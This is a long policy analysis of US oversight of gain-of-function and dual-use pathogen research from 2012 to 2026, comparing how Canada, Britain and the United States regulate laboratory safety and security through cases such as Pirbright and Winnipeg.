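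In March 2012 the government started moving its reviews to an earlier stage by adopting a policy on "dual use" research, meaning work whose results people could also use to do harm. Federal agencies had to check their projects on 15 pathogens and toxins against a list of seven worrying outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. The idea came from a 2004 National Research Council report on biotechnology and terrorism, according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). Flu researchers, who had voluntarily stopped their H5N1 work, resumed it in January 2013, a month before the government issued two more documents on risky research (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

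### How many deaths to expect from an accident

CDC's mishandling of anthrax was one of several embarrassing accidents in the summer of 2014. CDC also learned that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. If leading federal laboratories could make such mistakes, a university might lose control of an altered flu virus.

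Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a physician who directed a health security center, tried to estimate the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their calculation has three parts:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infected worker × chance that the infection causes a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

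For the first part, they used records from high-containment laboratories that worked with select agents. These laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. In published models of flu outbreaks, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an epidemic that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic in a given year.

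Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that the virus would infect about a third of the world's population and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those it infected, which means at least 20 million deaths and possibly more than a billion. A 0.01 percent chance of 20 million deaths equals 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which is the low end of their estimate. The high end is 1.4 million.

The 2,000 expected deaths a year are an average. In any given year, a laboratory would almost certainly kill nobody, but it would have a very small chance of killing millions. That chance grows with the amount of research. If 10 laboratories did this work for 10 years, the same estimates would imply a 1 to 10 percent chance of a pandemic.

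The result depends on the assumption that a laboratory altering flu viruses is about as accident-prone as the average laboratory in the records, even though most of those laboratories handled other germs. It also depends on the assumptions that a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people, and that it would remain deadly while doing so.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier rejected basing the risk estimate on average laboratories. The Rotterdam laboratory had a specially built facility and experienced, vaccinated staff, and it could treat and isolate anyone exposed. Accounting for these and other protections, he estimated that such research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The lowest risk in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is once in 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 3 million.

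Fouchier was right that a specific laboratory can be much safer than average. But a number as small as one in 33 billion is hard to defend, because it comes from multiplying the failure rates of many safeguards, which works only if they fail independently. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail once in a million times. But if a tired or badly trained worker can make both fail, the second might fail in a tenth of the cases where the first does, and both would then fail once in 10,000 times. Nobody had enough accident records from flu laboratories to say which of these cases was closer to the truth.

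The other main reply was that the calculation left out the benefits. In Gillum and colleagues' summary of that debate, many virologists think gain-of-function experiments help explain how viruses evolve and how to design vaccines. Critics answer that scientists could learn much of this from less dangerous substitutes, and virologists reply that substitutes often fail to show how the real virus infects, persists or spreads.

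Neither Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate nor Fouchier's included the risk of a deliberate attack. Someone could add that risk by multiplying the chance that a person steals the virus, or recreates it from the paper, by the resulting deaths. The accident estimate had a starting point of four infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, but nobody had a comparable figure for theft or copying.

### A thousand pages on two risks

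In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, 10 of which NIH later exempted, and lasted until December 2017.

During the pause, NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to compare the risks and benefits. Its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) runs to more than 1,000 pages and assesses accidents and malicious acts separately.

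Gryphon assessed accident risk by simulating mishaps, such as spills and torn gloves, and the outbreaks they could cause. Accident records were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably, so Gryphon mostly compared an altered virus with its natural relative in the same laboratory. Many alterations made little difference, but a few, such as those that helped a virus spread or evade immunity, could make an outbreak considerably worse.

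Gryphon couldn't assess malicious acts the same way because it had no reliable figure for how often people would attempt them. Instead, it studied past incidents, considered who might want a virus and how they could get it, and asked what new information a published paper would give them. It could describe the plausible attacks and rank some of them, but it couldn't calculate a risk of attack to compare with the risk of an accident.

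Reviewers can still use two such assessments together by working out a break-even point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project's accidents would cause an expected 100 deaths a year and that a single successful theft would cause an expected 50,000. The risks would be equal if a theft succeeded once in 500 years. Reviewers would then only need to judge whether successful thefts were likely to be more or less frequent than that. An expert on insider crime and the head of a laboratory might disagree, but they would be disagreeing about the same number.

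In May 2016 the biosecurity board, drawing on Gryphon's work, advised the government that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. It wanted reviewers to examine that subset before agencies funded it.

In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services set up a review that covered both accident risk and malicious-actor risk, at least for the projects that reached it. Its committee examined projects likely to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. Its members had expertise in safety, security, law, ethics and several sciences. They had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method existed, and whether the laboratory could work safely and securely.

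NIH decided which projects to refer to the committee, which reviewed no more than a handful in its first several years. The earlier dual-use rules stayed in force, so a university could still have to put the same project through a separate review for misuse. Because the government published little about the committee's work, outsiders couldn't tell whether few projects were dangerous or NIH was referring too few.

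### A joint policy that never took effect

According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), the biosecurity board began discussing further reforms in January 2020 but suspended that work because of the coronavirus pandemic. The pandemic also exposed a weakness in the 2017 definition. Covid killed a small fraction of the people it infected, so a similar virus might not have counted as highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the board's draft proposals would have extended reviews beyond germs with high fatality rates, and that its members also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

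In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) replaced the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework with one policy. Category 1 covered dual-use research, and Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Under NIH instructions issued in January 2025, a researcher who thought a project might belong in either category would work with a local review body to decide. Both kinds of research thus entered review the same way, though they kept separate definitions. The rules also prohibited federal funding for either kind in seven countries, including China, Iran and Russia, as West and Bohn explain in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (2025).

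Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for being clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. People who would have to apply the policy were less satisfied.

In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists to Reno, Nevada, for a two-day discussion of the policy. Participants supported its aims but often couldn't tell which research it covered. One noticed that the policy covered altering the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, and said that scientists at their university did this all the time with lower-risk organisms. Others asked what a risk mitigation plan should contain and whether the federal inspectors would be the same people who already inspected select agents.

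Participants also recognized why the officials had written broadly. With a list of pathogens, staff know what to check, but they may assume that anything missing from it is safe. A general description covers new dangers, though two universities may apply it differently. The workshop's participants were invited and don't represent every institution, but the policy depended on people like them.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy in its *Implementation Update* that week, so there is no evidence of how well the joint review would have worked in practice.

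Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its vague wording could stop low-risk research, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NIH flagged and paused projects that summer. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills more people than most infectious diseases, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so an altered strain would be unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

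### Seven outcomes and one test of harm

The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, and they took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

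1. The agent does more harm. This includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
2. The agent disrupts protective immunity or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. The agent resists useful drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. The agent infects different species or different tissues.
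6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. Scientists bring back an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is an outbreak that fills so many hospital beds that the health system stops working properly. Information that could help someone do harm also counts.

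Neither condition depends on whether anyone intends the harm. An escaped virus and a stolen one could both overwhelm hospitals, so a reviewer can consider the damage first and then how the virus might get out. In this respect the policy combines the two risks more fully than the 2024 version did.

The seven outcomes closely follow the list in the 2012 dual-use policy, which officials wrote to find research that people might misuse. Under that policy, research that matched the list was subject to review, and only if it involved one of 15 agents. Now a match can lead to a ban, and the agent can be any that causes disease or other harm. Because the list was meant to select work for closer examination, using it as half of the definition of forbidden research makes the ban depend heavily on the other half, the test of societal harm.

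### From a scientist's signature to a federal recommendation

Suppose a microbiologist asks NIH to fund a study of how a bacterium responds to a new drug. The study isn't intended to produce resistant bacteria, but it might. The microbiologist must first decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, "potential" gain-of-function research, or neither, and confirm this in writing. A university official certifies the application.

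If the project may qualify, the microbiologist and a local review body prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The body needs at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to include local residents and members of the institutional biosafety committee on the body.

If NIH is interested in funding the project, the microbiologist and the local body write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. They send both to a single independent body that reviews projects for every federal funding agency. This body must include specialists in biosafety, biosecurity, medicine, law enforcement, ethics and other fields. Intelligence agencies must also have a chance to contribute information. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30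 days in an emergency or when national security requires it. NIH then decides.

If NIH funds the project, the local body checks it at least once a year. A scientist who sees that the work may now be dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. The scientist and the university can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years for failing to recognize and report this change. Awards must also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so a false certification could lead to a fraud case.

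The central review body may also audit up to 25 percent of the "negative attestations", in which scientists state that their work isn't covered. If agencies received 20,000 negative attestations a year, auditing the full 25 percent would mean 5,000 audits, or about 20 every working day, on top of the reviews of new projects.

The audit rate will affect how many projects scientists declare. Suppose the only drawback of declaring a project is a 90-day wait, and the penalty for wrongly leaving it out is the loss of five years' funding. Ninety days is about 5 percent of five years, so a scientist has reason to declare a project if the chance of punishment is above 5 percent. If auditors check a quarter of attestations, the chance is that high when the scientist sees more than a 20 percent chance that an auditor would object to the omission. If they check 1 percent, hardly any doubtful project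 is worth declaring on this calculation, although conscience, colleagues and the fear of a fraud case would also matter.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. A scientist may use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that OSTP will instead convene a group to monitor research that combines biology with AI.

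This boundary makes more sense for accidents than for misuse, because a design on a computer can't infect its maker, but someone else can copy it. The month before the policy came out, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, because AI may make it easier for attackers to obtain biological weapons. Like the research policy, screening would apply when somebody tries to turn a design into a living thing, but it would also cover buyers who receive no federal money.

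### Unclear boundaries and missing guidance

The policy prohibits research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome if the consequences could be serious. Research that only "could potentially" have that outcome is allowed after review. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not define a substantial risk, so a scientist who estimates the chance at 5 percent can't tell whether the project needs a review or is banned.

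The policy is also unclear about medical benefits. Under a footnote, reviewers must weigh the benefit of new treatments against the potential harm, yet the policy describes dangerous gain-of-function research as work that nobody should do under any circumstances. Reviewers could reasonably read the policy as a ban with no exceptions, or as a ban only on projects whose risks exceed their benefits.

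The policy's main table allows potential gain-of-function research after review, but under its definition, a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". This probably means reviewers should require changes to the experiment until it no longer poses the danger. The safeguards the policy names for such plans are mostly security measures, including cybersecurity, limits on access to laboratories, and early notice to journals. The policy leaves containment largely to other rules, which NIH's draft biosafety policy would revise.

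Guidance from the funding agencies could settle many of these questions. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, to set up the central review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. As of early December, there appears to have been no announcement of the body, the guidance, or the lists of foreign entities that federally funded scientists may not work with.

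These delays matter because flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist, according to NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH still listed the projects as paused in September, so some scientists may have been waiting for about a year and a half. That is six times the 90-day target for the review itself, which has not yet begun. Universities must set up their local bodies by mid-January, perhaps before they know what standards to apply.

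### Supporters and critics

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) emphasized the independent reviews and the new requirement that every life scientist assess the risks. Supporters can fairly say that earlier systems let the scientist who wanted the money and the agency that wanted the research decide whether anyone else should review it. Under the new policy, outsiders can at least check some of these judgments.

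The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the prohibited categories are so broad that halting the research would impede the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. That would help with accidents, but it wouldn't prevent a well-trained scientist in an excellent laboratory from publishing something dangerous.

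Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and said the policy was intended to discourage infectious disease research generally, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter controls for more than a decade, thought officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording is probably unclear if even someone who wants stricter rules can't tell whether these are stricter.

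Hospital specialists also disagreed, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members, while consultant Vangie Dennis welcomed the emphasis on careful oversight and transparency.

### Better decisions or longer waits?

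The H5N1 episode supports considering accidents and misuse together before research begins. If separate reviewers each weigh only one risk, they can also both approve a project whose benefits outweigh either harm alone but not both combined. This is the reverse of the mistake described earlier, in which two agencies each reject a worthwhile limit on data.

There is almost no evidence that joint reviews lead to better decisions in practice. The 2017 committee considered few projects and published little, the 2024 policy never took effect, and the 2026 review body has no public record. By contrast, the wider scope and the delays are already visible.

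Those delays and the broad scope came mainly from decisions other than reviewing both risks together. The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents and lasted three years. The scope grew in 2026 because officials dropped the list of agents, which they could also have done in a policy about accidents alone. A joint review of a short list of viruses would cover far fewer projects. The wait since 2025 has been long because the government paused research before reviewers were in place. The record suggests that reviewing both risks together is sound in principle and that the government has repeatedly failed to test it.

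Joint review could be tested on old proposals, starting with the 21 projects that the government paused in 2014. One panel would assess only accidents, a second only misuse, and a third both, without seeing each other's answers. If the joint panel nearly always agreed with the accident panel, adding misuse would have changed little. If the joint panel often refused or altered projects that the other two had approved, or found one change that reduced both risks, that would be good evidence for joint review. Experts outside the government could then judge whether the different decisions were better.

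Current reviews could provide evidence about delay. Suppose scientists declare 400 projects in a year, each waits 90 days, and the review body approves 380 without changes. Those 380 projects would lose a total of about 94 years of research time so that reviewers could alter or stop the other 20. The delay might be worthwhile if one of the 20 could have caused a pandemic, but not if reviewers only asked for better locks. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how long each review took, what it changed and which risk prompted the change. They would also need the audit results, because a system that delays hundreds of harmless projects may still miss a dangerous one that scientists never declared.

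The review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out information that could compromise security. It doesn't have to report waiting times or judge accidents and misuse separately, but it will write its own procedures and could choose to record both. Its files won't include projects that scientists never propose because they fear a refusal. To estimate how many there are, someone would have to compare the change in grant applications after the 2025 order for tuberculosis and other affected diseases with the change for diseases the order barely affected.

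## Does independence matter more than separation? National biosafety regulators compared

A reviewer can understand both accidents and misuse and still be lenient with a laboratory that belongs to the same department. The usual protection is independence, which here means that a regulator does not own, fund or buy from the laboratories it oversees. Independence is a different choice from institutional separation, because a government could have one independent regulator for both risks, or two regulators that each answer to a laboratory's owner. Canada, Britain and the United States have made different choices on both points.

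### Who licenses, inspects and punishes

During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Canadian officials could not find out which laboratories held the virus, because no law required laboratories to tell them. Canada created the Public Health Agency of Canada in 2004, partly for that reason. Since December 2015 the agency has had full powers under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which covers both the safety and the security of human pathogens. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), which compared the American select agent program with foreign regulators, reported that the Canadian law applied to thousands of pathogens, while the American list had 66 agents and toxins. Canada also requires security clearances for a short list of the most worrying pathogens.

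Britain's system also began with an accident. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. The government then gave the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its workplace safety regulator, responsibility for laboratories that handle pathogens. Parliament later gave responsibility for security to a different department, the Home Office. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens, and police advisers inspect their security.

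In the United States, CDC and USDA jointly run the select agent program, which covers both safety and security, while NIH's rules apply only to the institutions it funds.

| | Canada | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | Public Health Agency; the food inspection agency for some animal diseases | HSE licenses work with listed animal pathogens and receives notice of work with human ones; the Home Office receives notice of security-listed ones | CDC or USDA, for select agents |
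| Who inspects | Mainly the Public Health Agency | HSE for safety; police advisers for security | CDC and USDA |
| Who punishes | The agency can suspend work; courts can impose up to 10 years in prison | HSE can stop work and prosecute; police enforce the security law | CDC and USDA suspend registrations; separate offices impose fines; the Justice Department prosecutes |
| Does the main regulator's own agency run laboratories it oversees? | Yes | No | Yes |

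The two British bodies work closely together. HSE tells the counterterrorism office which pathogens laboratories hold, trains the police advisers and joins some of their inspections. The police visit laboratories less often than HSE does and have no fixed schedule. British and Canadian officials told GAO that dealing with biosafety also addresses many biosecurity problems, which may be why the British accept a secondary role for the police.

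Canada gives licensed laboratories and the people working in them an unusual protection to reduce the fear of reporting mistakes. If they report an accidental release, an infection, or a missing or stolen pathogen, prosecutors can't use that information against whoever reported it, unless it was false or misleading. Thomas Butler, the Texas researcher whose report of missing plague vials led to an FBI investigation, had no such protection. Prosecutors in Canada can still use other evidence, but the country's approach shows that one law can cover both accidents and theft while protecting those who report them.

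### Pirbright, 2007

On August 3, 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The disease rarely harms people, but it spreads quickly among livestock and shuts down exports. The farm was a few miles from Pirbright, where a publicly funded institute studied the virus and a private company, Merial, made vaccines against it. The cattle had a strain from a 1967 outbreak that was no longer circulating in animals, but both the institute and Merial were using it.

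Investigators could not prove which of them had released the virus. They thought it had most likely survived in waste water and leaked from old, damaged drains during a very wet summer. Trucks from a building project then probably carried contaminated mud onto a road near the farm. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government and farmers roughly £150 million.

People at the site had worried about the drains for years. The institute, Merial and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money.

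Defra was in an awkward position in that discussion because it licensed and inspected work with animal diseases and was also one of the institute's main customers. As the regulator, it could have insisted on new drains, but it had reason to expect that it would end up paying part of the bill. Such an arrangement can delay a repair even if everyone acts in good faith.

The government asked Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the commission that supervised HSE, to review the rules. His review recommended a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens, with HSE as the inspector and enforcer. HSE neither bought research from Pirbright nor set its budget, so the case for choosing it doesn't depend on Callaghan's background, even though that background makes his preference unsurprising. HSE took over inspections in 2008. Defra kept the power to issue licenses until 2015 and still makes policy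 on animal diseases.

British officials and laboratory staff later told GAO that the change had strengthened oversight of animal pathogens and given laboratories one agency to deal with. These are opinions from people who work in the system and don't show that leaks became rarer. A regulator with no stake in the budget could have ordered the repair sooner, but it would still have needed funding.

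Pirbright is often used to argue for a single regulator, which is partly right. Britain merged its oversight of human and animal diseases but kept security separate from safety, under the police. The inquiry recommended moving enforcement away from the laboratory's customer.

### Winnipeg, 2019

Canada has kept the kind of arrangement that Britain abandoned. Its Public Health Agency both regulates laboratories and runs one, the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, where scientists work with Ebola.

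In 2018 the agency learned that a Chinese patent named one of its leading Ebola researchers, Xiangguo Qiu, as an inventor, and it began an inquiry. At the end of March 2019, while questions about Qiu were still open, the laboratory shipped Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Qiu had helped arrange the shipment, and the laboratory's managers had approved it. In July the agency removed Qiu and her husband and colleague, Keding Cheng, from the laboratory, and it dismissed them in January 2021. Canada's intelligence service concluded that Qiu had hidden close ties to Chinese institutions and lied about them. The police investigated but had brought no charges by February 2024, when the government released most of the documents. The agency has said the shipment was unrelated to the removals.

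One agency was responsible for both safety and security, owned the building and employed the scientists. Supporters of a single institution for both might have expected it to act faster.

An outside regulator might have questioned the shipment more freely, because it would not have been criticizing colleagues. But pathogen inspectors mostly check licenses, containment and clearances. The evidence about Qiu came from a patent, emails and intelligence work, and an inspector from another ministry would probably not have seen most of it.

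Later events show the conflict of interest more clearly. The government refused to give Parliament the uncensored documents, and in 2021 it took the Speaker of the House of Commons to court to keep them secret. Members of Parliament later read them under an arrangement in which former judges decided what to release, and concluded that most of the deleted passages protected the agency from embarrassment rather than protecting the country's security. When an agency both runs a laboratory and guards secrets about it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is protecting the country or itself.

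### GAO's five tests

GAO judges oversight by five criteria, which it had earlier applied to nuclear safety and to oil and gas. In 2017 it found that the select agent program fell short on all of them:

- **Independence** requires a regulator to be structurally separate from those it oversees. CDC and USDA's animal and plant health service both had laboratories registered with the program.
- **Ability to perform reviews** requires access and working knowledge. Inspectors could enter any registered laboratory, but the program had not worked out which activities were most dangerous.
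- **Technical expertise** requires enough qualified staff. USDA had asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems.
- **Transparency** requires giving key information to the people most affected. The program told laboratories little about one another's accidents.
- **Enforcement authority** requires clear and sufficient power to compel compliance. The program had the power but used it inconsistently.

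USDA and CDC had tried to deal with the first problem by having each agency lead inspections of the other's laboratories. But in 2015 USDA led at least three inspections of laboratories that it owned or helped to run, because, officials said, they had overlooked the new rule. CDC inspectors also took part in inspections of CDC laboratories, because USDA's staff knew less about human diseases. Greater independence could therefore mean less expertise. Program officials and many laboratory representatives told GAO that they valued having CDC and USDA scientists close by to explain unfamiliar techniques.

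From 2003 through 2016, the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. That could mean federal laboratories were better run. It is harder to explain why the program referred several laboratories to the health department's inspector general for failing to kill select agents completely, but not the department's own laboratories after two such incidents in 2014.

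Moving the program out of CDC would not have removed every obstacle to punishing the government. The inspector general had decided not to fine federal laboratories, partly because the government would be paying itself. Even HSE, which is independent, cannot fine or prosecute other parts of the British state.

Experts who advised GAO also thought the program had emphasized security over safety. Inspectors spent much of their time counting vials, which the experts thought did little to prevent theft. Some checked that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. USDA officials replied that the program had a mandate to focus on security and might lose sight of its original goals if it moved too far toward safety. They added that security was much easier to check. An inspector can see whether a door has a lock, but it is harder to tell whether people work safely when no inspector is there.

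This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts, and it is better evidence for separation than anything at Pirbright or Winnipeg. An agency with only a safety mandate would have had less reason to count vials. Yet Canada's agency has both safety and security mandates and does not count vials at every inspection. Canada and Britain began regulating laboratories because of accidents, and the United States because of terrorism, so an agency's origins may shape its habits as much as its formal duties.

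GAO reports that all 11 of its recommendations have since been carried out. The two agencies wrote a joint procedure for trading inspections, and they now check before each visit that the right agency is in charge. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. The program also began to schedule inspections partly by risk. These changes improved the program without requiring a new agency, but it is still part of two organizations that own laboratories.

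### Do regulators with other jobs perform worse?

Three countries and two scandals are a small sample. Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, used a much larger one in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He asked whether agencies that combine regulation with other work, such as collecting revenue or promoting an industry, perform worse than other agencies.

The data came from the George W. Bush administration, whose budget office graded nearly every federal program from 2002 to 2008. Carrigan matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and used the part of each grade that measured whether a program had met its goals. The scale ran from 0 to 100. Carrigan (2012), the doctoral dissertation behind the book, gives these averages:

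| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

After Carrigan controlled for agencies' budgets and political leanings, those with mixed duties still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, a gap equal to a fifth of a typical mixed agency's score. Comparing agencies within the same department gave almost the same result.

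In Carrigan's figures, mixed agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programs, which averaged 49.0, and their other programs, which averaged 48.2. This doesn't support the usual explanation that such agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. Staff at mixed agencies were slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but the gap in performance remained after Carrigan took this into account, so employee confusion doesn't fully explain it.

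The grades have weaknesses. The executive branch was grading its own programs, as a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. A Republican White House gave conservative agencies noticeably higher marks, so Carrigan adjusted for politics. An agency could also score well by meeting modest goals. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so the true gap between them and the mixed agencies could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 points.

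A correlation also can't show what would happen if Congress split a mixed agency. Lawmakers may combine duties when the work is difficult and closely connected, so separate agencies might do even worse. Carrigan studied one example in depth, the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected their payments. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. But its revenue staff had worked in Colorado and most of its regulators near the Gulf of Mexico, so collecting money had not obviously distracted anyone from safety. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that Carrigan doubted a further split was the answer, because dividing tasks makes them harder to coordinate. Carrigan put more of the blame on politicians and a public that wanted more drilling.

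The study's most important limit for biosafety is that Carrigan counted an agency as having mixed duties only if it did something besides regulate. CDC has mixed duties in this sense because it runs laboratories as well as regulating them, but an agency that only regulated, covering both accidents and theft, would not. The study therefore modestly supports independence but provides almost no evidence on whether to separate accident risk from misuse risk.

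### Why the three countries can't settle it

Britain has an independent main regulator and separates safety from security. Canada has neither feature. If Britain had the better record, nobody could tell which feature caused it.

The missing combination exists in the nuclear industry, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees both the safety and the security of civilian reactors. Congress created the commission in 1974 because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The commission withdrew some information after the September 11 attacks, but it still publishes inspection reports and the locations of nuclear facilities. So an independent regulator can handle both risks without keeping every accident secret. The commission's job is easier than a laboratory regulator's in one respect, because reactors are few and conspicuous. At least two of its inspectors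 work full-time at every commercial nuclear plant, but no country could afford to staff every laboratory that way.

Disasters are also too rare to compare. In 2017 Britain had 434 registered high-containment laboratories and Canada had 63. If each laboratory had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious leak each year, Canada would have an 88 percent chance of a decade without one and Britain a 42 percent chance, because Britain has more laboratories. Even if Canadian laboratories were five times as likely as British ones to have a serious leak, Canada's chance of a decade without one would be 53 percent, still higher than Britain's.

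Counting smaller accidents would provide more data, but countries count different things. The American program records every needle prick involving a select agent and ignores those involving most other germs. Some of the 276 "laboratories" registered with it in 2016 were institutions with several laboratories each. HSE puts enforcement actions and prosecutions on a public register. Swiss regulators don't share information on laboratory exposures because they think these rarely affect the public. A country with more recorded accidents may just define accidents more broadly or have laboratories that report them more honestly.

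The cases are more useful as evidence of how oversight fails. At Pirbright, a regulator was involved in an argument over who should pay for a repair. In the United States, a program was more lenient with its parent department's laboratories than with others. In Winnipeg, an agency had its own reputation to protect. All three problems came from a regulator's ties to a laboratory, not from having one body cover both risks. That is a good reason to put independence first, though people who looked for conflicts of interest were more likely to find them. The evidence on separation is thinner and mixed. Vial counting in the United States suggests that attention to one risk can reduce attention to the other, while Canada's experience suggests that it doesn't have to.

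### Proposals for a new American agency

Several groups think the United States should replace its current system of biosafety and biosecurity oversight. In 2024 David Gillum, who helped run the Reno workshop on gain-of-function policy, and two colleagues proposed a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. It would take over the select agent program, oversight of gain-of-function research, DNA screening, permits to import pathogens, and rules on laboratory animals. It would also keep a register of all laboratories at the two highest containment levels and oversee both private and federally funded research. It would not conduct or fund high-risk research itself.

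Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, renewed the argument and described the recent executive order and bills as "top-down, rigid, and reactive". NTI (2025) has also asked Congress to create a national agency. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, takes the firmest position on independence and would keep the new body apart from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research.

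The argument for covering private laboratories is strong. In December 2022 a city code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through a hole in the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed laboratory with vials labeled as dangerous pathogens. IFP's *Biosecurity in the Trump Era* cites the discovery in favor of a confidential national register like those in Canada and Britain. A register would let the next inspector find out at once whether a laboratory had permission to be there, even though people running an illegal laboratory would not register it.

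Congress has been considering narrower bills. The Risky Research Review Act, from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to decide whether federal agencies may fund dangerous experiments. The president would choose its members from experts in biosafety, biology and national security, with Senate approval, according to *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. Unlike the review body in the July 2026 policy, the board would thus consider both risks and take the final decision away from agencies like NIH. It would have no authority over privately funded work.

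The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill from early 2026, would have the Commerce Department require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The screening would cover private buyers, but the department's main job is to help American business. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and no bill to create the full agency seems close to passing.

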